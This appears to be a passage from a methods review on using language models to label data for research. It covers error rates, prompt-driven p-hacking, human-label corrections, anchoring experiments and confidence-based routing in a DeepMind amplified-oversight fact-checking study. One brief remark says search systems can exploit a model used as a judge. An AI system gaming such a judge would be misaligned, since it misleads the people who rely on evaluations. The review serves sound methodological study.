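The combined error rate averages the share of cases with no real difference where the labels showed one and the share of real differences that the labels missed or reversed. For GPT-4o, these shares are 26 and 36 per cent, which average to the 31 per cent reported for the strongest models. The average gives equal weight to true and false hypotheses, but in a field where most hypotheses are false, the 26 per cent would matter more.

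GPT-4o's labels produced false differences as often as the smallest Llama model's did, but they far less often missed a real difference or reversed its direction. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by 41 per cent on average.

Highly accurate model labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so half the time. High agreement between human annotators on a task also did not predict fewer wrong conclusions from model labels.

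The team also fitted a regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Whether the analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57 per cent of the variation the regression explained. The task accounted for 21 per cent, how close the result was to the significance threshold for 10 per cent, F1 for 8 per cent and the choice of model for 2.5 per cent. The prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples together accounted for about 0.1 per cent.

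These shares can mislead because they divide up only the 15 per cent of variation that the regression explained. The task therefore accounted for about 3 per cent of the total. Wording can also matter more than the tiny share for prompts suggests, since the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than ten points of F1 on average. The regression already included F1, so any benefit from more accurate labels was counted under accuracy instead of under the prompt.

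Because wording changes the labels, a researcher can keep trying prompts until one gives the desired result. Among hypotheses for which human labels showed no difference, 94 per cent had at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70 per cent. There were roughly 100 combinations per hypothesis, and even a good instrument will produce some false results in that many uses, so the finding partly reflects how much freedom researchers have to choose which result to report.

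*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers guard against p-hacking by publicly registering their analysis and then running it on the next model released, which they cannot have tried beforehand. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests judging replication by the distribution of results over many runs. It also recommends examining where models disagree to decide whether a study needs several models or only the best one.

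### What human labels added

Without statistical correction, model labels produced false differences in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, even when researchers replaced some of the labels with human ones. With as few as 100 human labels, a correction called confidence-driven inference reduced this to about 5 per cent. It resembles the corrections described in the previous section, but assigns more of the human labelling to items the model has probably got wrong.

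The corrected analyses missed many more real differences than analyses that simply mixed human and model labels. Correction raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher making a new claim may accept this to avoid a false discovery, but one screening for effects to study further may not.

The team also tried using the human labels alone. A random sample of 100 produced few false differences, and a sample of 1,000 reduced the combined error rate to about 20 per cent, better on average than any method that used a model. Small samples produce few false differences partly because tests on them detect few differences of any kind. Suppose a label applies to 30 per cent of texts in one group and 40 per cent in another. With 50 human labels from each group, a standard test would detect the difference only about 18 per cent of the time.

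The comparison also favoured human labels because the team drew each human sample from the same labels that defined the correct answer. The samples could therefore contain sampling error, but not the labelling errors that newly hired annotators would make.

### How much of the error comes from the benchmark

The team removed texts on which annotators had disagreed, to get a clean reference, and treated the remaining human labels as correct. They also classed each result as significant or not, which can exaggerate small discrepancies. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04, the model's result counts as a false positive even though the two analyses nearly agree. When the human result was just short of significance, model labels produced a false positive almost 70 per cent of the time.

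When model labels led to a wrong conclusion, the estimates from human and model labels differed by more than chance would explain in 58 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Counting only these cases as errors would lower GPT-4o's combined error rate from 31 to very roughly 20 per cent. But the estimates also differed by more than chance in 21 to 28 per cent of cases where the conclusions matched, so comparing conclusions alone misses some errors. Error rates also remained high for results far from the significance threshold.

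All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. In the Llama family, the combined error rate fell from 50 per cent at one billion parameters to 37 per cent at eight billion and 32 per cent at 70 billion, so the second increase in size helped less than the first. Wang and Li tested three 2026 models (see the previous section) and got mixed results, and their three datasets are too few to estimate a new overall error rate.

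A broader objection is that human coders have many of the faults critics attribute to models. They can be biased, misread instructions and be unable to explain their choices fully. They also get tired, and their understanding of a category can shift as they work. One experiment gave people and models the same rewordings of annotation instructions, and some kinds of rewording made both less stable. Social scientists have long dealt with such problems by writing detailed codebooks, measuring agreement and discussing disputed cases, and they can apply the same methods to a model's labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) takes this view, comparing the model to a trained coder following a codebook rather than to an autonomous judge.

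This is a good argument against holding models to a standard that people do not meet, but it also implies that models need checking. When several people share the labelling, some of their mistakes cancel out, whereas one model labelling everything can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A researcher can also try new prompts until one gives a convenient answer, at almost no cost, while hiring and instructing new annotators for the same purpose would be slow and expensive.

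### Can a model replace one annotator?

If human annotators disagree with each other, a model cannot match them all, and an accuracy of 80 per cent might be excellent or poor. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual annotators. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items.

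Suppose three doctors and a model label 100 radiology reports. The test sets aside the first doctor and compares how well the model and that doctor agree with the other two on each report. Say the model does better on 12 reports, the doctor does better on 8, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as the doctor on 92 per cent of reports, and the doctor does at least as well as the model on 88 per cent.

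The model "wins" against this doctor if its percentage is significantly higher than the doctor's minus a margin, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. With a margin of ten points, the test compares the model's 92 per cent with 78 per cent (the doctor's 88 minus ten), and the model wins easily (p ≈ 0.001). With no margin, its lead of four points could well be chance (p ≈ 0.19). The test repeats this for each doctor, adjusts for the number of comparisons, and passes the model if it wins against at least half of them. Because of the margin, a model can pass even if its labels are slightly worse than a person's.

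Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and prompting technique passed on nine of the datasets. This is encouraging for researchers who can test many combinations, but it doesn't show how often a typical model passes.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) report such a rate in *AltRA-Test*, which extends the method to data where different people labelled different items. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, a model passes if the test shows that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10 per cent. The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35 per cent) passed. When each model used the best of five prompting techniques, 95 (47 per cent)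 passed. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, and in many of the pairings that passed, the model's label increased agreement.

These tests support using a model as one annotator among several, but they do not show that it can replace the whole group, because a label that works well alongside two human labels may still be wrong when it is used alone. Because the tests measure agreement with people, a model that shares the annotators' mistakes can pass. Omar and colleagues add that a model can pass while misrepresenting a minority of annotators.

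A model that passes the earlier test can still lead a study to wrong conclusions. The study that tested 2,361 hypotheses applied the earlier test to five of its tasks. On most of these, models that compared better with individual annotators led to fewer wrong conclusions, but some models that passed still distorted the results. This can happen when a model makes no more mistakes than a typical annotator but its mistakes are concentrated in one of the groups being compared.

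### Estimating what a group thinks

There is a case for preferring a model to a human annotator on some questions. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) considers projects where researchers want to know what share of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. One woman's opinion can't answer that, so researchers can either average several women's own opinions or ask a person or a model to estimate the share.

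The expected squared error of an average of k estimates is

bias² + correlation × variance + (1 − correlation) × variance / k

Bias is how far estimates are off on average, variance is how much they scatter, and correlation is how much their errors move together. Averaging more estimates reduces only the error from uncorrelated scatter. Opinions from randomly chosen members of the group have no bias and independent errors, so their average keeps improving as more are collected. A single estimate from a model is comparatively good because the model's estimates vary little, but asking the model again does not remove its bias.

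For example, suppose 30 per cent of women would call a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it is typically off by 46 percentage points. The average of four women's answers is typically off by 23 points, and the average of 50 by 6.5. A model that always overestimates the share by 15 points is therefore more accurate than the average of four women's answers but less accurate than the average of 50.

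Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, with at least 50 people from each target group giving their own opinions. For women's opinions, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. Single estimates from the GPT models they tested were also more accurate than single human estimates of what women, men or non-binary people would think, even when the person estimating belonged to the group. This is a practical advantage because many projects collect only a few labels per item. But matching the average of four women's answers is a modest standard, since a model could be off by 23 points in the example and still meet it.

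The advantage also depended on the model and the group, and changing the model family could reverse the result. On a separate set of conversations, errors grew as the target group became more specific and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

Switching on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse. Its written reasoning suggested that it had stopped predicting how the group would react and had started making its own judgment from a definition of toxicity. Researchers need direct answers from group members to notice such a shift. Amin and colleagues also accept that some decisions require the people affected to take part, however accurately a model predicts their views.

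### How published studies validate model labels

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals for papers from 2022 to September 2025 that used a language model to measure a social concept. They found 27 papers with 50 such tasks, mostly annotation. The papers reported no validation for eight of the tasks, five of which were used in a main analysis.

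Researchers usually checked the model by comparing its output with an existing measure of the same concept, as they did for 39 tasks. For 30 tasks that measure came from people, but for six of those the papers did not report how well the people agreed with each other. For 16 tasks, researchers used labels from other software, sometimes alongside human labels, and they rarely checked that off-the-shelf tools worked for their purpose.

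Some human-labelled samples were also tiny, such as 50 of 68,000 posts in one study. If a model gets 45 of 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 79 to 96 per cent. A random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no examples of a category that applies to 2 per cent of posts.

For 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept, with no definition. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was "offensive." Desai and colleagues warn that this lets the model, rather than the researcher, determine what the concept means.

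Comparing model labels with human labels cannot reveal a poor definition if the human coders used it too. Desai and colleagues therefore recommend additional kinds of evidence. For example, if a model labels survey answers for how safe people feel in their neighbourhood, researchers could check whether the labels correlate with the number of working street lamps. They could also test the model on complaints that have nothing to do with safety. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind.

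### Validation without human labels

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, proposes a way to check model labels without human labels. Human labels are costly and sometimes unreliable, and some may come from a model. Hansen cites an estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers use language models to do their tasks.

The method tests whether a label is good enough to help recreate the text. Suppose a model labels a news passage "negative". A model then writes many new passages from that label, perhaps with guidance on style and length, and software measures how close they are in meaning to the original. To set a threshold, the researcher repeats the comparison, replacing the original with passages written from the label. If the original matches the new passages much less closely than these replacements do, the researcher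 rejects the label.

Two preliminary tests guard against circular reasoning. The model must recover the right label from passages written to fit that label, and passages written from different labels must differ clearly in meaning. Hansen found that larger and newer models passed these tests more often. The tests can still miss a model that swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them, though Hansen considers this very unlikely.

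A less extreme version seems more plausible for contested concepts. Suppose a researcher wants "offensive" to cover only slurs, but the model applies it to any rudeness. The model labels rude posts "offensive", writes rude posts when asked for offensive ones, and later classifies those posts as offensive. When asked for posts that are not offensive, it writes polite ones that are clearly different. Its label could pass every test and still be wrong by the researcher's definition. A person who knew that definition would find the mistake by labelling a few rude posts.

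## Experiments in which people review a model's suggested label

Most of the studies so far relied on labels that people had made without seeing the model's. Many projects instead show people the model's label and ask them to correct it, which looks quicker than labelling from scratch. The risk is anchoring, the tendency of a person's judgment to stay close to a value they have already seen.

### What suggestions did to the labels

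Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with preregistered hypotheses and 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "family and friends" for people who had influenced a health decision. In each version of the task, five workers labelled every excerpt, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

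One group worked without help. A second saw GPT-4's suggested labels in a line under the text, a third saw the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, and a fourth found the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. The team also repeated the second group's setup with suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

Suggestions did not save time, as Schroeder and colleagues had expected they would. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may account for the extra time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of suggestions on speed. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers but did about as well as the other workers on test questions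 hidden among the excerpts.

The workers' labels became much closer to GPT-4's. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose, depending on how many of the five workers had to agree.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

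Unanimous agreement was most common when the form already had the labels highlighted. Telling workers that the labels came from AI did not stop the labels from influencing them, since three-of-five agreement was at least 81 per cent in every version.

The model's score rises if researchers measure it against the reviewed labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the majority labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels had not changed. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The increase was largest where the model and the unassisted workers had disagreed most. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support" but stayed at 0.81 for talk of a post-pandemic future.

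Showing workers a model's labels could also change a study's findings. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which a speaker based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of three personal motives. Workers who saw GPT-4's tags found 19, which tied it for second most common. A health department that read the assisted workers' labels might decide to publish more statistics.

### Why a majority vote stops working

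A majority vote improves on individual judgment because independent mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose five reviewers each get 20 per cent of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same item, which happens with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

Now suppose all five see a suggestion from a model that is wrong on 10 per cent of items. Each reviewer adopts the suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges alone. When the suggestion is wrong, each reviewer errs with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the majority is wrong 81 per cent of the time. When the suggestion is right, each reviewer errs with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the majority is almost never wrong (0.5 per cent). Over all items, this gives:

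| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer is wrong | 20% | 14% |
| Two reviewers agree | 68% | 82% |
| The majority of five is wrong | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| Model's accuracy when scored against the majority | 85% | 98% |

The suggestions make every reviewer more accurate but make the majority label less accurate. An experiment that scored only individual reviewers, or that measured agreement, would show an improvement. The model is right 90 per cent of the time in both columns, but it looks slightly worse than that when scored against the unassisted majority and nearly perfect when scored against the assisted one. With more reviewers, the majority's error rate would fall towards zero if they worked without suggestions, but would rise towards the model's own rate of 10 per cent if they worked with them.

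Even in this example, suggestions would make the majority label more accurate if the model erred on fewer than about 6.6 per cent of items. But a team cannot learn the model's error rate from reviewers who have seen its answers.

### Did the labels get worse?

Reviewers' labels are not necessarily wrong because they are close to the model's. The New York labels call for interpretation, and when Schroeder and colleagues had 15 unassisted workers label the same excerpts in a preliminary exercise, agreement was low to moderate. Someone scanning 20 tick boxes can also easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may help them catch it.

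People do overlook labels. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) re-examined labels that the language-learning company Duolingo had collected on what short sentences imply about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. The labels the original annotators applied were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels. But recall was often only about 0.5, meaning that they missed about half the sentences a label fit. That figure probably overstates how much people miss, because the team chose a sample rich in disagreements between people and a model and had also revised the labelling rules.

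*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a study from an annual evaluation of search systems, provides stronger evidence for the model. Judges rated on a three-level scale how well cited documents supported the statements in AI-written answers. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly 56 per cent of the time when they worked from scratch and 72 per cent when they edited its ratings. The ratings of an independent person who examined disagreements correlated better with GPT-4o's than with the first human judge's. So although the higher agreement looks like anchoring, some of it may have come from judges giving better labels.

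An older experiment separated the two possibilities by having people compare the finished labels blind. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) worked with five students who had months of experience marking the grammar of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student labelled every word from scratch and a second corrected the result. Two more students corrected the output of two parsers, programs that analyse grammar. Nobody told the reviewers whether a person or a program had produced the labels they were correcting.

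Both parsers scored about 82 per cent against the labels that had started with a person. Each scored 88 or 89 per cent against corrected versions of its own output, and 84 or 85 per cent against corrected versions of the other's. The fifth student then ranked the competing labels without knowing their origin. Students in this role preferred the labels that had started with a person in 57 to 64 per cent of disputes. So the reviewers had missed errors, though in a large minority of disputes the students judged the parser-based label better.

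The judges' preference was stronger, at 74 to 85 per cent, when a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers proposed than when both had proposed it, at 52 to 58 per cent. The parsers were far weaker than today's language models, and the quality of the suggested labels matters. Berzak and colleagues note that an influential 1993 project found the opposite, that correcting machine labels was faster than labelling from scratch and produced better labels.

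### Experts

The students in that experiment were well trained, which suggests that skill does not fully protect annotators. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four specialists in international policy assign topics from a list of 20 to the paragraphs of interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled two transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Each transcript was labelled with suggestions by one specialist and without them by another.

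GPT-4 had a precision of 44 per cent and a recall of 58 per cent when scored against the unassisted specialists, and 71 and 80 per cent when scored against the assisted ones. Cohen's kappa between specialist and model ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 without suggestions and from 0.62 to 0.84 with them. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value for this difference, but they calculated it from individual paragraphs, and four people with four transcripts are a weak basis for any general estimate.

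Unlike the crowd workers, the specialists saved time. Excluding one whose work was interrupted, they worked through 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. They had more time to save because an hour-long interview takes much longer to read and label than a short excerpt. But they may have worked faster partly by reading less closely, and the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

Suggestions also affected which topics the specialists thought of. At an earlier stage, two of them listed 27 topics without help. The other two started from GPT-4's list and ended with 12, mostly by merging or deleting its entries. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were not on GPT-4's list. One of those five was policing and surveillance, which the specialists who had found it defended firmly. People reviewing a suggested label have little reason to ask whether the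 scheme is missing a category.

### Tasks with a right answer

A 2024 study by Xinru Wang and colleagues, summarised by Megagon Labs, could measure over-reliance directly because it had both an answer key and an unassisted group. Participants judged either how two sentences relate logically or what stance a text takes. Some saw no model output, some saw the model's label, and some saw its label with an explanation.

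When the model was right, people did better the more help they had. When it was wrong, people who saw its label did worse than people who saw nothing, and adding the explanation did not help. On the logic task, the group with labels and explanations still did better overall, because the gains on correct labels outweighed the losses. On the stance task, the groups did not differ significantly. An average over all items can hide a large change in which items people get wrong.

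Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, found that wrong labels also misled crowd workers judging whether statements were true. But workers felt less confident when they made these mistakes, so low confidence ratings might help a team find them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), showing people arguments both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but they did no better than with a search engine. Later experiments have tried showing the evidence without a verdict. In medicine, trials have found that wrong advice misleads doctors too.

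Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's but had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count.

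Careless deference does not seem to explain that last figure. On another table, where the suggestion was correct but confirming it required specialist knowledge, only 21 per cent of workers handled it correctly. Most rejected the right answer, which suggests that they did not understand the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite contrary evidence. But no group worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the same mistakes people would have made alone.

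The random assignments allow firmer conclusions about some ways of organising review. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, which led them to reject fewer figures. They missed more errors but also overruled fewer correct values, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions, which might have made workers more careful. Workers who had earlier expressed favourable views of AI missed more errors, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between workers may explain this. Beck and colleagues propose, but did not test, having one group judge the suggestions and another supply corrections.

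### Keeping the human label independent

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to collect the human label before showing the model's. Gao and colleagues did this at Duolingo because of the anchoring that Choi and Schroeder had found. A senior expert then checked some labels at random and reviewed selected cases where the annotator's label differed from the model's, keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team did not compare this procedure with showing suggestions first, so the evidence for it comes from experiments like those above. Most of the labour saving is lost because a person still has to label every item. The expert also sees both labels and can still anchor on either.

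When an expert reviews only disagreements, it matters a great deal whether the reviewer labels an item before or after seeing the model's suggestion. Suppose the expert is always right, and the reviewer and model are those from the earlier example. If the reviewer labels first, the two differ on 26 per cent of items and make the same mistake on 2 per cent. If the reviewer sees the suggestion first, they differ on 10 per cent and make the same mistake on 6.8 per cent. The second arrangement is cheaper and sends fewer items to the expert, but it leaves more than three times as many errors in the items the expert never sees.

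Disagreement between models can also help a team decide where to direct human effort. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed 93 per cent of the time on texts that the models labelled alike and 60 per cent on those they labelled differently. Berzak's results also support this, since approving a label was riskiest when the second parser had proposed a different one. But if experts agree only 60 per cent of the time on the disputed texts, one expert's ruling will not settle them, and a team may need several experts for those texts or a clearer definition of the label.

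A model can also choose which passages people read without showing them its labels. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with assessors from NIST, the US standards agency, who judged whether passages were relevant to a search. In one version, a model discarded passages it considered irrelevant and the assessors judged the rest without seeing its labels. In another, they edited its labels. Neither version seemed to rank search systems more like the fully manual process than the model's labels alone did. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) replies that search systems can exploit a model used as a judge. To test this weakness, one team had entered systems that used a model's relevance judgments for their final ranking.

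A less laborious safeguard is a blind control sample, in which people label a random subset without suggestions while the rest of the project continues as before. Counting reviewers' corrections is not a substitute, because the count does not show how far the suggestions influenced them. *ROBoto2* (2025), which presents a tool that helps experts assess the risk of bias in clinical trials, acknowledges this limit. The tool can count every change experts make to the model's output, but the paper does not measure the output's influence on them. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports 70 to 80 per cent agreement between a model and two annotators, but the annotators could see the model's labels, so the agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. The team then tried a blind version but went back to visible labels for a further 160 texts.

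In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained annotators worked blind on 60 responses to people seeking emotional support. A sample of that size can reveal gross failures but may miss anchoring. In the search evaluation, blind reviewers matched the model 56 per cent of the time and assisted reviewers 72 per cent. With 60 items in each group, a difference that large would fall just short of statistical significance, while with 200 in each it would be clearly significant.

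The statistical corrections described earlier also require labels from people who have not seen the model's labels. In the chatbot example, the plain correction lowered the estimated share of harmful outputs from 13 to 9 per cent. If reviewers had seen the model's labels and adopted half of those they would otherwise have disputed, the correction would have lowered the estimate only to 11 per cent, and the confidence interval would not have reflected the error.

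A separate verifier can pick out doubtful labels for people to redo. Wang and colleagues trained one on about 150 features drawn from the text, the model's label and the model's explanation. It found wrong labels better than a method based on the model's own probabilities. If the verifier is a second language model, it may be less independent of the first than it seems. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) calls this danger circular validation. In the New York data, Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, higher than either model's F1 against the labels of unassisted people.

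A good verifier also makes it more important to hide the model's label from reviewers. A better verifier sends people a larger share of items the model got wrong, and Wang and colleagues found that seeing the model's label made people less accurate on such items.

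## Experiments that divide rating work by the model's confidence

The simplest way to pick out doubtful labels is to use the model's own confidence. In confidence-based routing, a team accepts the labels the model is confident about and sends the other items to people. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in a study first posted in October 2025. The study is part of a wider effort to use AI to help people supervise AI, called "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes amplified oversight in DeepMind's plans for keeping advanced systems aligned.

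### Sending doubtful sentences to people

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The reference label was the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers.

The model rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web for evidence for and against them, and picked out short verbatim quotations. It then explained its verdict on each claim and called the sentence accurate only if every claim was accurate.

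The team ran this process 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left an average of 33 runs. The model's label was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 runs gave the verdict "accurate", the label was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.75.

The model was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. The majority vote of ordinary online raters, with five or six ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6 per cent. (An appendix gives 84.7 per cent, which is still below the model.) The team then used the human verdicts only for the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The model was right on 60.5 per cent of these and people on 71.3 per cent, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. The gain comes from a simple sum:

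routed accuracy = model's accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − model's accuracy on them)

Here that is 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 89.3.

Routing helps only if the model often gets low-confidence items wrong. Researchers usually ask for calibrated confidence, meaning that labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that is right 87.7 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported a confidence of 0.877 for every sentence, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which sentences to check.

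People also have to do better than the model on the items they receive, so their errors must not overlap too much with the model's. Human raters also found the 280 sentences harder than the rest, but the model's accuracy fell much further. Learning-to-defer methods train the router on people's mistakes as well as the model's, so that it sends an item to people when they are likely to do better, rather than simply when the model is unsure. These methods usually treat people's accuracy as fixed, which the DeepMind team's later results call into question.

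The improvement of 1.6 percentage points, or about 31 sentences, was statistically significant (p = 0.012). However, the team chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the gain, so the true gain is probably slightly smaller. Routing still did better than either people or the model alone, which combinations of people and AI often fail to do.

### Evidence without a verdict

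The team then tried to make people more accurate on the low-confidence sentences. It assigned raters to ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the model's fact-check, and the other nine saw different parts of it. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | All 280 sentences |
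|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45 per cent is worked out from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who saw everything but the confidence score over-relied on the model. They did best when it was right and far worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score did not prevent this, and showing only the model's verdict and confidence score also misled raters. Showing the verdict alone caused no statistically significant harm.

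Search results and quotations helped people when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model may find useful evidence even when it draws the wrong conclusion. Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference, and neither did a pair of fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

Routing makes over-reliance on the model more harmful. A rater who copied the model would be right on 88 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60 per cent of the 280 that routing sends to people. Assistance that works well on a whole dataset can therefore do badly on the part that people see.

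Showing raters evidence was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, but its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The harm from showing reasoning with verdicts was much clearer (p < 0.001), and it persisted when the team offered to double the pay of raters who got at least 80 per cent right.

### How much of the gain came from practice?

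To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the team repeated the evidence condition with a larger group. The majority vote of these assisted raters was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences, and routing with their verdicts reached 91.3 per cent accuracy overall. This was the study's best result, two percentage points above routing with unassisted raters.

However, the unassisted raters in that comparison came from the first round of the study. The assisted raters came later, after the team had opened the task to everyone who had taken part before. Many of the assisted raters had therefore practised, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have raised their accuracy.

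A third round suggests how much practice mattered. By then, individual unassisted raters were right on 82.7 per cent of all sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right on 74.1 per cent, close to the 75.1 per cent that individuals in the larger evidence group had achieved with help. Routing with a majority vote of these practised, unassisted raters was 90.3 per cent accurate, although each sentence had fewer ratings than in the first round.

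So practice may account for half or more of the two-point gain. An exact split is impossible because the third-round raters had probably practised more than the evidence group, and no unassisted group worked at the same time as the evidence group. The safest estimate of the effect of evidence comes from the ten simultaneous groups, whose raters were less practised. There, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points on the 280 sentences.

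In the third round, evidence no longer made a detectable difference, with routing reaching 90.5 per cent with it and 90.3 per cent without it. The fullest assistance, which combined evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. A team that tests an assistant on new staff and then keeps using it for a year could make its reviewers less accurate.

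### Whether confidence works on other tasks

Agreement among repeated answers worked well as a measure of confidence in the fact-checking study, perhaps because each run did its own searches. It worked much less well on difficult science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), members of a graduate computing class asked several OpenAI models each multiple-choice question 50 times. In 77 per cent of the tests of GPT-4.1, at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those high-agreement tests. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often, and its majority answer was wrong in 36 per cent of its high-agreement tests.

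A model can give the same answer 50 times because it has learned a misconception or tends to pick options in a certain position. Ding found that the order of the options explained part of the apparent confidence. Training that makes a model's answers more consistent may therefore make consistency a less useful measure of confidence.

Teams can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, did this with 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, 15 of which they used for their main results. On the median task, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 19 per cent of items and was right on 95 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same confidence to 86 per cent of items and was right on 64 per cent of them. A rule to accept every label with a confidence of at least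 0.9 would save little human work with Fable and accept many wrong labels with Luna.

How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy can also depend on the task. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for every label instead of writing text. When Jev was at least 90 per cent confident about features of Indian English, it was right 92 per cent of the time. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, it was at least 90 per cent confident on 78 per cent of items but right on only 38 per cent of those, compared with 37 per cent of all items.

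Passing Jev's doubtful items to a larger language model often works well, because the two make different mistakes. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second model, the combination had a median accuracy of 63.9 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for Haiku alone, and cost about a quarter as much. This would have helped little on the empathy task, where none of the 19 language models had an average F1 above 0.32. An older, much smaller classifier trained on human labels had reached 0.72.

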